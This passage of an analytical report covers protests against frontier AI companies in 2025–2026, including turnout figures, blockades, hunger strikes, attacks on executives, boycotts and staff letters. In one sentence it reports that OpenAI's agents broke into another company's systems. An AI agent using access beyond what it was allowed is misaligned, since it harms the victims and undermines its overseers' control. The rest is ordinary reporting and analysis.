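| Local AI state of emergency | Stop the AI Race, September 2026 | San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors |

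A chief executive could promise a conditional pause immediately, without asking a government. The company would give up little at first, because it would have to stop only when its rivals did. For the same reason, one company's promise would not slow AI development. Every major company, including the Chinese ones, would have to join, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

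A treaty could provide the checks. La Nación reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit Nate Soares runs, published a draft international agreement in May 2026 modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But marchers in San Francisco can't put electoral pressure on China's government, and the American president they were appealing to had called warnings about AI a hoax.

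Irreplaceable's freeze has a different problem. Only Congress could force companies to stop while it writes the rules, so it would have to act twice, first to impose the freeze and then to replace it. This is possible, since legislators sometimes pass a short moratorium to give themselves time, but it would require a majority for stopping AI development before there was a majority for any particular way of regulating it.

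Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to make decisions about AI, but these might never slow it down, because the members could decide that they like it. Transformer notes that climate and economic campaigners have often asked for such assemblies, with little success. Making an assembly's verdict binding would also require members of Parliament to give up some of their power.

### How many people took part

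The available counts come from journalists, organisers and marchers, and they often disagree. For the London march of 28 February 2026, PauseAI claimed more than 300 people, Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards. These figures are consistent if some people came for only part of the day. A marcher guessed 300 in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), and thought the true number was probably between 200 and 500. The 100 people mentioned in Evans's sceptical column, *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026), were at the warm-up rally. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the group wrote that she had marched with "thousands", which is almost certainly wrong, since the organisers claimed no more than 500.

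The *San Francisco Chronicle* reported over 200 people at the 11 July march in San Francisco, according to Hindustan Times. rf-news put the crowd at about 350 and Financial Express at about 400, but neither identifies who counted. Hunter (2026), who photographed the march, wrote only of "hundreds" in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*. Since 400 is also "over 200", the reports may differ mainly because people counted at different times and with different degrees of caution.

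Two later events in the city were much smaller. On 17 September, about two dozen protesters gathered outside Dreamforce, a software conference that had brought about 43,000 people to San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). KQED found about the same number outside OpenAI during the October walkout.

PauseAI UK led hundreds of people through London from the BBC to the gates of Downing Street on 21 November, according to Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

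| Date and place (2026) | Organiser | Main demand | Turnout, and who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Executives' support for a pause | Over 300 (PauseAI); 300 at the peak (Transformer); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug) |
| 21 March, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | Nearly 200 (Trazzi) |
| 11 July, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and others | Conditional pause | Over 200 (*San Francisco Chronicle*); about 350 (rf-news); about 400 (Financial Express) |
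| 17 September, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Pause and a global treaty | About two dozen (Torrez); "dozens" (Africanews) |
| 20 October, about 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | Freeze until there are rules | About two dozen at OpenAI in San Francisco (KQED); national total unknown |
| 14 November, about 20 cities in several countries | Stop the AI Race | Treaty banning superintelligence | About 150 in San Francisco (La Nación); about 100 in Paris (the French organisers) |
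| 21 November, London | PauseAI UK | Pause and tighter regulation | "Hundreds" (Anadolu) |

The day of the week probably explains part of the variation. The two smallest crowds were on a Thursday and a Tuesday, when most people are at work or in class, and all the others were on Saturdays. But attendance didn't grow steadily across the three Saturday marches in San Francisco either, which drew nearly 200 people in March, between 200 and 400 in July and about 150 in November. The November organisers were holding rallies in about twenty cities at once, so some people who might have travelled to San Francisco could protest closer to home.

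Judging by crowd counts, the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems does not seem to have brought many new people to the San Francisco protests. The July march took place before the public learned of the break-in, and the September, October and November events took place afterward.

PauseAI UK is more optimistic about growth and says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. Transformer reports that a protest in the summer of 2025 attracted only a few dozen people, so the increase to 300 in February was even faster. But Pull the Plug also helped to bring people to the February march. One participant, commenting on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, estimated from online sign-ups that three people came through Pull the Plug for every one through PauseAI, whereas PauseAI UK says the two groups were equally represented. PauseAI would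 have brought about 75 of the 300 marchers on the first estimate, hardly more than it drew alone the summer before, and 150 on the second.

A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* pointed out that the claimed doubling trend implied 600 marchers by October 2026. "Hundreds" came in November, which is too vague to show whether the trend held. Even if the doubling continued, PauseAI UK would not reach the million marchers it hopes for until about the end of 2032. Its organisers don't expect to get there by steady growth alone. They think a serious AI accident would suddenly bring people out.

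Organisers have also repeatedly described their marches as the largest ever. PauseAI did so in 2023 and again in February 2026, and Trazzi claimed the American record in March. These claims may well be true of protests devoted to AI risk, though few had been held before. That category excludes the 2023 strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors, which lasted months and were partly about AI.

The July march against the AI companies was small compared with the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration. More than 7 million Americans, about one in fifty, joined those demonstrations on 18 October 2025 in over 2,700 places, according to The Nation's *Views From the “No Kings” Protests* (2025). Peoples Dispatch's *7 million took to the streets across United States for “No Kings* (2025) puts the San Francisco crowd at 50,000, 125 times the highest figure for the July march. Both publications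 sympathised with the protesters, and Peoples Dispatch does not say who counted, but even a crowd of 10,000 would be 25 times the July figure.

The comparison is a little unfair, since "No Kings" had the backing of large national organisations and opposed a president about whom nearly every American has an opinion. AI protesters are also spread over many cities. But if each of the roughly twenty rallies on 14 November had drawn 150 people, as San Francisco's did, the worldwide total would have been about 3,000.

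### Present harms or extinction?

Transformer's reporter found that most campaigners against AI belong to one of two camps. Safety campaigners worry about a catastrophe that could kill everyone, while ethics campaigners worry about what AI is already doing to workers, artists and people under surveillance. The two camps have been arguing with each other since the first open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

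Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply to the letter nine days after it appeared. The letter had cited their well-known paper on the dangers of large language models in support of its warnings. They objected that the letter dwelt on imagined future minds and neglected the harm that companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of all-powerful AI helped the companies by making their products sound more impressive than they were. They wanted governments to force companies to disclose what data they train on and to hold them responsible for what their products do.

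People who fear extinction usually answer that it could never be put right, whereas a court can compensate an artist and a legislature can ban a surveillance system that has turned out badly. Waiting for proof would therefore mean waiting too long. They can also partly answer the charge of hype. It is fair to suspect executives who warn of danger while raising money, but the charge is much weaker against university researchers such as Bengio and Russell, who aren't selling chatbots.

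In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether fear of extinction distracts people from present harms. Among more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who read about existential risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. That is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. It doesn't settle whether legislators and donors, who have limited time and money, neglect other subjects when they focus on extinction.

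The camps also want different things, and on this point the critics have a stronger case. The pause that Stop the AI Race proposed in July would leave every existing system in use. It would not compensate illustrators whose work companies have already used for training, or switch off facial recognition cameras. Stricter rules on training data and surveillance would do little to stop a company from building superintelligence.

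### What each side gains and loses by marching together

Despite these differences, organisers described the February march in London as the first coalition march of AI activist groups. Maxime Fournes, head of PauseAI's global organisation, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," but argued that they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

Protesters want AI development to slow down for many different reasons. In London, an author of picture books feared being replaced, a lecturer who had won a court case against Apple attacked the power of technology companies, and many marchers talked about the water and energy that data centres use. In San Francisco in July, Financial Express reports, marchers complained of rising rents, job cuts and environmental damage as well as the threat to humanity's survival. Rents and jobs are easy to connect with AI there because AI companies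 are hiring highly paid staff while other technology firms lay people off.

The groups also need each other's members and skills. PauseAI UK says that many of its supporters had never campaigned before, whereas Lurken and the founders of Irreplaceable had years of experience in the climate movement. A full-time PauseAI volunteer, replying to *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, argued for continuing to share marches, saying that the crowd grew, the message suffered little, and people who first worry about losing power over their own lives can come to worry about extinction.

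The marcher who wrote the essay had mixed feelings about the march. He thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, but otherwise expects AI to do a lot of good. He heard a few references to extinction among speeches about monopolies, shareholders and nuclear power, and felt he had supported a general left-wing protest against big technology companies. He enjoyed chanting "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but was angry when others shouted "Techbros, back in the basement!" He said he might join another PauseAI march, but probably not one with a partner group he disliked.

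He is only one person, but his reaction illustrates how insulting tech workers in a chant makes them harder to recruit. Many of the people who take extinction most seriously work in technology or have friends who do, and employees have far more leverage over an AI company than marchers. PauseAI UK's members argued at length afterwards about whether to use the word "techbro", and one participant thought those against it had won.

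Ethics campaigners take a risk too. They gain PauseAI's international network and its ties to prominent scientists, but the public demand at the February march was a pause, which would do little for most of their causes. Listeners who find extinction far-fetched may also dismiss complaints about surveillance from the same platform.

The assembly after the march showed how little a mixed crowd may agree on. At one table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three about other things. People at another table said they could all agree on one proposal, to let users hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp. Concern about autonomous weapons might unite the two camps better. Research by Social Change Lab, which Transformer saw before publication, found that no other issue was as likely to make the public view AI as a threat.

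Pull the Plug has called its own London march for 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI UK's, and invites any organisation concerned about AI to join. It will start outside the BBC, as PauseAI UK's did. *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, Yeni Şafak's report on the November march, quotes three marchers. All three talked about superintelligence or extinction, and none mentioned jobs, rents or data centres.

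## Do blockades and hunger strikes help or hurt the cause?

Some activists have gone further than marching by blocking company doors, occupying an office or refusing to eat. Only a few people take these risks each time, and they hope their sacrifice will win them influence despite their small numbers.

### What activists did and how the companies responded

Stop AI has protested at OpenAI's San Francisco offices since 2024, and police have arrested several of its members. Its best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025. Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* put the crowd at about 35 and reported that protesters locked the building's front doors. They wanted OpenAI shut down, a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, and a federal investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former employee who had accused OpenAI of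 breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide.

The group had said at least six people would risk arrest. Police arrested three for trespassing, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, and OpenAI did not comment at the time. One organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, later stood trial for her part in the blockade. It took place on a Saturday afternoon, so it probably kept few employees from working.

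On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their work immediately. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), he also asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and call for an end to its development. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Amodei had neither replied nor met him, though he had arguably met the second request before the strike began, by signing the 2023 statement on extinction.

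Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter began his. He made a smaller demand, that DeepMind halt development if other companies did the same. He lasted about a week before he fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors, as The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reported. Denys Sheremet, who had started alongside him, planned to carry on. Six months later Trazzi led nearly 200 people through San Francisco with much the same demand. The hunger strike may have helped him recruit them, though he also spent those months organising.

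On 10 August 2026 more than 30 students occupied the front lobby of OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington, a few blocks from the White House. They had just attended a training session run by the Sunrise Movement, the Young Democratic Socialists of America and QuitGPT, which urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Police made 13 arrests about two hours into the occupation, by Sunrise's count. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, quoted a student organiser who was worried about jobs, drinking water and the influence of technology companies on elections. The organisers called on elected officials to "Dump Big Tech". The article includes no response from OpenAI.

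Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November 2026 drew protesters back to its San Francisco headquarters. Members of Stop AI had sung outside the building two days earlier, and the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the local radio station KALW (*Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week*, 2026). About three dozen people had arrived by 11 a.m. on the day of the debut, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which summarises a *Guardian* report. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* puts the crowd at more than 100, presumably because others came later.

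Many of those protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Later that day Stop AI blocked the entrance, and police arrested about four people. Another 30 or so protested outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, where police detained several. Whether or not the protests deterred any investors, the share sale raised about $81 billion, the most in history.

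### The case for disruption

The activists' case for breaking the law, or for endangering their own health, has roughly five steps:

1. AI companies are putting everyone's life at serious risk, and there is little time left.
2. Letters, elections and legal marches will not stop them soon enough.
3. A blockade or a hunger strike attracts attention, or imposes costs, that a legal protest cannot.
4. The attention or the costs will move somebody who has the power to stop the companies.
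5. The harm done by the protest is small compared with the harm it may help to prevent.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, said at a Stop AI press conference that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads" and that people were being told to lie down and take it. If that is accurate, inconveniencing some office workers for an hour matters very little by comparison.

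Critics reply that the danger is disputed. The median AI researcher in 2023 put the risk at 5 percent, and most Americans do not rate it as high. Activists can answer that 5 percent is an appalling risk to impose on everyone, and that the companies' own leaders have described the danger. Kaufmyn said she blocked OpenAI's gates partly because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the worst case would be "lights out for all of us".

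This is a good answer about the size of the risk, but it doesn't show that anyone who sincerely believes lives are at stake may break the law. Opponents of abortion who block clinic doors believe lives are at stake too. Someone who supports AI blockades but objects to clinic blockades needs to argue either that the belief about AI is better founded or that the people AI blockades inconvenience have a weaker claim to be left alone. The second argument is fairly easy to make, since a patient kept from a doctor loses more than an engineer who gets to work late. The hunger strikes largely avoid this problem because the strikers endanger only themselves.

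Activists also disagree with their critics about whether legal methods have failed. The students in Washington carried signs reading "OpenAI Bought My Senator", and Common Dreams reports that Leading the Future, a pro-AI political committee, was expected to spend $200 million on the midterm elections. One can reasonably doubt that a letter to a senator can compete with that. But large-scale legal protest has hardly been tried, since the biggest American march drew at most 400 people. Coxon would say there isn't time to build a mass movement, because he thinks Anthropic is among the few organisations that might achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027.

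Law-breaking doesn't guarantee attention, either. The San Francisco Standard sent a reporter to meet Reichstadter and listen in on his video call with Sheremet, which it probably wouldn't have done if he had spent two weeks handing out leaflets. But when Stop AI held a press conference on the steps of City Hall before Kaufmyn's trial, about 20 members came and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Reporters may lose interest in hunger strikes and blockades as activists repeat them.

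The argument is weakest in the step from attention to results. The Black students who sat at a Woolworth's lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960 wanted Woolworth's to serve them. The store lost customers for as long as it refused, and it could end the protest by agreeing, which it did after almost six months. Stop AI blocks the doors of companies, but it wants a permanent ban, which only governments can impose. Blocking a door also doesn't delay the training of a model, which continues in a data centre elsewhere. Even if Amodei had agreed to everything Reichstadter asked for, other companies could have continued without Anthropic.

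Some of the protests suited their targets better. Trazzi asked DeepMind for a promise that its leaders could have made the same day. The students chose an office that works to influence legislators, though Congress was in recess at the time.

Protesters outside a company's offices may also hope to reach its employees. Krueger, who had himself urged people to take non-violent direct action, doubted at the November protest that this would work. He thought that some of Anthropic's staff had "really drunk the Kool-Aid" and become too accepting of the company's approach.

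If blockades cost the companies almost nothing and employees are hard to persuade, blockades would have to work mainly by influencing the public. Their success would then depend mostly on how people react when they hear about them.

### What experiments say about public reactions

The best-known evidence against disruption comes from *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by the psychologist Matthew Feinberg, the sociologist Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. In six experiments, people learned about either a moderate or an extreme protest. The researchers called a protest extreme if observers saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The movements included animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump campaigns, so the results are unlikely to merely reflect dislike of one cause.

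In all six experiments, people supported the movement less if its protest had been extreme, and in five they also supported the cause itself less. Their earlier views on the issue made little difference. The researchers traced the effect to identification, or how much people felt the protesters were like them. People saw the extreme protests as immoral, felt less sympathy for the protesters and no longer wanted to be associated with them.

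A blockade of OpenAI resembles a blocked highway but is milder, because it inconveniences a company's staff rather than thousands of drivers. A hunger strike doesn't fit the definition well, because it harms nobody else and disrupts very little. The experiments don't show whether observers would still find a hunger striker too unlike themselves to identify with, or would admire him.

Willer and Feinberg then worked with the sociologist Brent Simpson on the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022) reported two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, but kept the description of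 the moderate group the same.

People supported a moderate group more when another group used radical tactics, but not when the other group had radical aims. This appears to be because the moderate group looked less radical beside one that destroyed property, so people identified more with the moderate group.

The two papers are compatible, because one measures support for the group that carries out the disruption and the other measures support for more moderate groups in the same movement. Applied to AI, they suggest that Stop AI's blockades would make Stop AI less popular and might make PauseAI more popular. The movement as a whole could gain or lose. A legislator who had read about a blockade might find PauseAI's lobbyists reasonable by comparison, but a voter who had heard only about the blockade might stop taking the whole subject seriously.

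A study of real protests found a small effect in the same direction. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted traffic for several days on the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no control group because everyone in the country was exposed to the same news, so something else that week could have contributed to the rise. The 2.6-point rise was also very small for a campaign that led to many arrests.

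Friends of the Earth has been a household name in Britain for decades, whereas most people probably can't tell PauseAI from Stop AI. A moderate group can't benefit from the contrast with a more radical one if people think they are the same. Stop AI and PauseAI also backed the same march in San Francisco in July 2026, which probably made them harder to tell apart. If PauseAI wants to benefit from looking moderate, it has a reason to avoid associating with Stop AI.

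Experiments of this kind may also make disruption look worse than it is. Participants in Feinberg's studies knew about the moderate protest because the researchers showed it to them. Outside the laboratory, most people never hear about a peaceful march of 200, so the realistic comparison may be between a blockade they dislike and a march they know nothing about. Most Americans already agree with AI campaigners about slowing down, but the issue has low salience. A protest that irritated people could still help the cause overall if it made them think about AI when they voted. However, nobody has shown that a blockade of an AI company does this, and blockades by a few dozen people have probably reached too small an audience.

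Disruption may also affect opponents differently from the general public. Eric Shuman and colleagues, in *Disrupting the system constructively* (2021), examined when protests by disadvantaged groups make members of the advantaged group willing to make concessions. Among those most resistant to change, disruptive but non-violent action worked better than either violence or conventional protest, because they saw both real disruption and constructive intentions. A chief executive afraid of losing to a rival is a rather different kind of opponent, but the finding still favours a demand the company could accept, such as a conditional pause, over a demand that it cease to exist.

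There seems to be no published experiment on protests against AI companies, though one would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could tell three groups of people about a march, a blockade or a hunger strike, each making the same demand, and not mention a protest to a fourth group. A week later, they could ask everyone how they felt about the demand and how much AI mattered to them. For now, evidence from other movements suggests that a blockade is more likely to lose activists supporters than to win them any, though it might slightly help more moderate groups.

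### Violence and threats

Blockades and hunger strikes are non-violent, and the groups behind them have said they mean to stay that way. In late 2025, according to one of Stop AI's leaders, Sam Kirchner, a founder of the group who was then 27, punched him in a dispute over the organisation, and the group expelled Kirchner. Kirchner disappeared a few days later. Members feared that he might attack OpenAI, so they warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

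No attack took place. The claims about what Kirchner intended come from the police and people who knew him, and he was still missing in July 2026. At the City Hall press conference, Kaufmyn used the livestream to tell him the group was worried about him and ask him to get in touch. Stop AI acted responsibly in raising the alarm about a co-founder. But unlike most of the group's protests, his disappearance made national news, and many people who have heard of Stop AI will have heard of it for that reason.

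The most serious attack on an AI executive so far took place on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. He faces federal charges and eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges*.

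Prosecutors say the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home was motivated by opposition to AI. Police reported finding a document on him that discussed human extinction and named AI executives, and Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* quotes an FBI official who called the attack planned and targeted. In May, the Associated Press (2026) reported that his lawyer blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". The lawyer later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. Both accounts could be true, since a person in a psychotic crisis can also hold views about AI and act on them. No court had ruled on either by 8 July, when a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

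Two days after the attack, a car stopped in front of the same house and a passenger appeared to fire a shot at it. Police arrested two people and booked them for negligent discharge of a firearm. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* gives no motive for the second incident, so there is no good reason to count it as an attack over AI.

In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No data centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home but unhurt. Gibson had spoken in favour of a data centre in his district a few days earlier. Police called the shooting targeted but had not identified a suspect, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. They gave no details of a motive, Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana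 politician*. Opposition to data centres is the apparent motive, but this remains an inference until the police know who wrote the note. In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials elsewhere in the country and arrests of residents at public meetings.

Campaigners quickly condemned both attacks. Protect Martindale-Brightwood, a neighbourhood group that opposed the Indianapolis project, said it had nothing to do with the note and that violence had no place in its work. After the attack on Altman's home, the head of the Future of Life Institute said violence had no place in the debate about AI. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had never had a role in the group, but disclosed that he had joined its online forum about two years earlier. None of the roughly 34 messages he posted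 there explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

Some critics think such rhetoric causes violence. They argue that if people hear often enough that a few executives are about to kill everyone, someone will eventually decide that blocking a door is not enough. One defendant who may have been psychotic is poor evidence for that claim, but the worry is reasonable, and Krueger's comparison with a gun to the head is the kind of language the critics have in mind. Campaigners can't simply stop describing a danger they believe in, but they can say clearly, before anything happens, that violence is wrong and would not achieve their aims, because an attack on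 one chief executive would not stop his company from training models, let alone its rivals.

Violence also tends to change what the public worries about. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Violence by protesters had the opposite effect, because newspapers and politicians turned from civil rights to law and order. To test whether the violence caused the change in votes, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, which kept people at home in some places after the murder of Martin Luther King. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans that year. Those protests were far larger than any against AI companies, so the estimates don't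 apply directly, but a similar change of subject followed the attack on Altman's home. Five days later, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) introduced the two organisations to *Fortune*'s readers as "the anti-AI groups facing questions".

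## Have AI companies changed course under outside pressure?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each done something their critics had asked for, or something close to it. Google DeepMind published a safety report sooner, OpenAI promised to amend a military contract, and both OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training. Whether outsiders deserve the credit depends on whether the company had already decided before the pressure began, what is known about how it decided, what else could explain the decision, and whether rivals that faced no pressure did the same.

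### Google DeepMind's late safety report

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it, to report the results publicly, and to explain whether governments or other outsiders had taken part in the testing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said the release was "experimental" and that a model card, which summarises a company's safety tests, would follow at the full launch. By then Google had offered the model to all its free users. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the missing report on 9 April, and Google published a short model card a week later. TIME later reported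 that an update on 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them.

PauseAI set out the complaint in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and called a protest in London for 30 June. It expected more than 100 people, and about 60 came.

The protest can't have caused the longer technical report that Google published in late June, because Google had promised one seven weeks before the protest, in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). If outsiders hastened anything that spring, it was probably the first card, and the credit would belong to journalists, since the card appeared a week after Nolan and Kahn's article and before the full launch.

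PauseAI's British chapter had more success with an open letter to Google, published on 29 August and signed by 60 MPs and peers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every government agency and outside firm that tests its models, with dates (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

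Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. But it also told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, only after releasing it to the public. It also named three private testers. This disclosure is the campaign's best-documented effect, because Google had avoided reporters' questions about the institute in April and answered them when TIME was reporting on the letter.

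Google's practice then improved. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, its report on the model's most serious risks was available the same day, according to The Stack. PauseAI UK says the AI Security Institute had access before release this time, and believes the letter was partly responsible.

That is plausible, because the change came after the letter and matched one of its main complaints. But Google has not explained its decision and may have had other reasons. The institute had been testing some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release since late 2024, so Google may have been catching up. New European rules for general-purpose models had also taken effect in August 2025, and California had passed a law on frontier AI safety in September. The letter may have helped settle an argument inside Google that these other pressures had started.

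Google still hasn't given the signatories everything they wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained that Google's safety documents for Gemini 3 did not name the outside testers. Google DeepMind (2025) named three testers the following month, the same three it had named to TIME. Publishing one report on time also doesn't commit Google to doing so for every model.

### The QuitGPT boycott

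On 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, saying that the department had accepted similar limits. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that QuitGPT gained about 10,000 Instagram followers after the news, by its operator's count.

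The largest figure for the boycott, 1.5 million people, comes from an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). The summary describes them as "mobilized", which could include anyone who signed a pledge or shared a post. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that 250.5 million people a day used ChatGPT on their phones. Even if all 1.5 million had been daily users and left for good, they would have made up about 0.6 percent of that total.

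Independent data show that many people reacted. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, found that American uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295 percent higher on Saturday 28 February than the day before. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls were about three times their usual level. ChatGPT downloads fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, while Claude's rose 51 percent on Saturday, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was the most popular phone app in the United States by Monday.

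These percentages may make OpenAI's losses look larger than they were, because few users uninstall the app on an ordinary day. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser. The figures exclude business customers, and they cover too few days to show how many people came back.

OpenAI made a concession but kept its Pentagon contract. Within days, Altman admitted that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of American citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

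Outside pressure is a better explanation here than in Google's case. OpenAI reopened its contract with the Pentagon a few days after announcing it, which companies don't usually do unless something has gone wrong, and the problem was the public reaction. It is much harder to say how much of that reaction QuitGPT caused. Many people would have deleted the app without a campaign, and hostile press coverage, OpenAI's own staff and Anthropic's sudden popularity may also have worried Altman.

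The boycott also did little for people who want to slow AI development. Many of those who left ChatGPT switched to Claude. Their switch rewarded Anthropic for setting limits on military use, but Anthropic is also a frontier AI company.

Research on earlier boycotts suggests that their success depends heavily on publicity. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King examined well over a hundred boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Most of the companies conceded nothing. A boycott was more likely to win concessions if it got a lot of press coverage and if the company's reputation or sales had already been declining. The success rate for all boycotts is probably lower, since King's sample left out those that the newspapers didn't report.

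In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), King and Sarah Soule studied how investors reacted to about 340 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. Prices fell by no more than about 1 percent on average. The fall was larger when the protest concerned workers or consumers and when newspapers covered it widely. It was smaller when the company had already been in the news often, presumably because investors already knew a lot about it.

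Frontier AI companies are in the news every day, so this evidence suggests that a march would hardly move their share prices. OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange. But QuitGPT fits King's findings quite well. It received wide press coverage and won a partial concession, although there is no sign that it did lasting damage to OpenAI's business.

### Why companies may listen to their own staff

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. The number of signatories later reached 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

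*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written by AI company employees, says the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. It warns that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society might need time to respond. It says competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

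The letter probably mattered mainly because it showed employees, executives and legislators how many insiders shared the worry. John Schulman, a former OpenAI researcher who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave much the same reason for signing. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. The signatories didn't ask their employers to stop anything, or threaten to strike or resign. Some of them help run the companies, so it would be misleading to call the letter a staff revolt against management.

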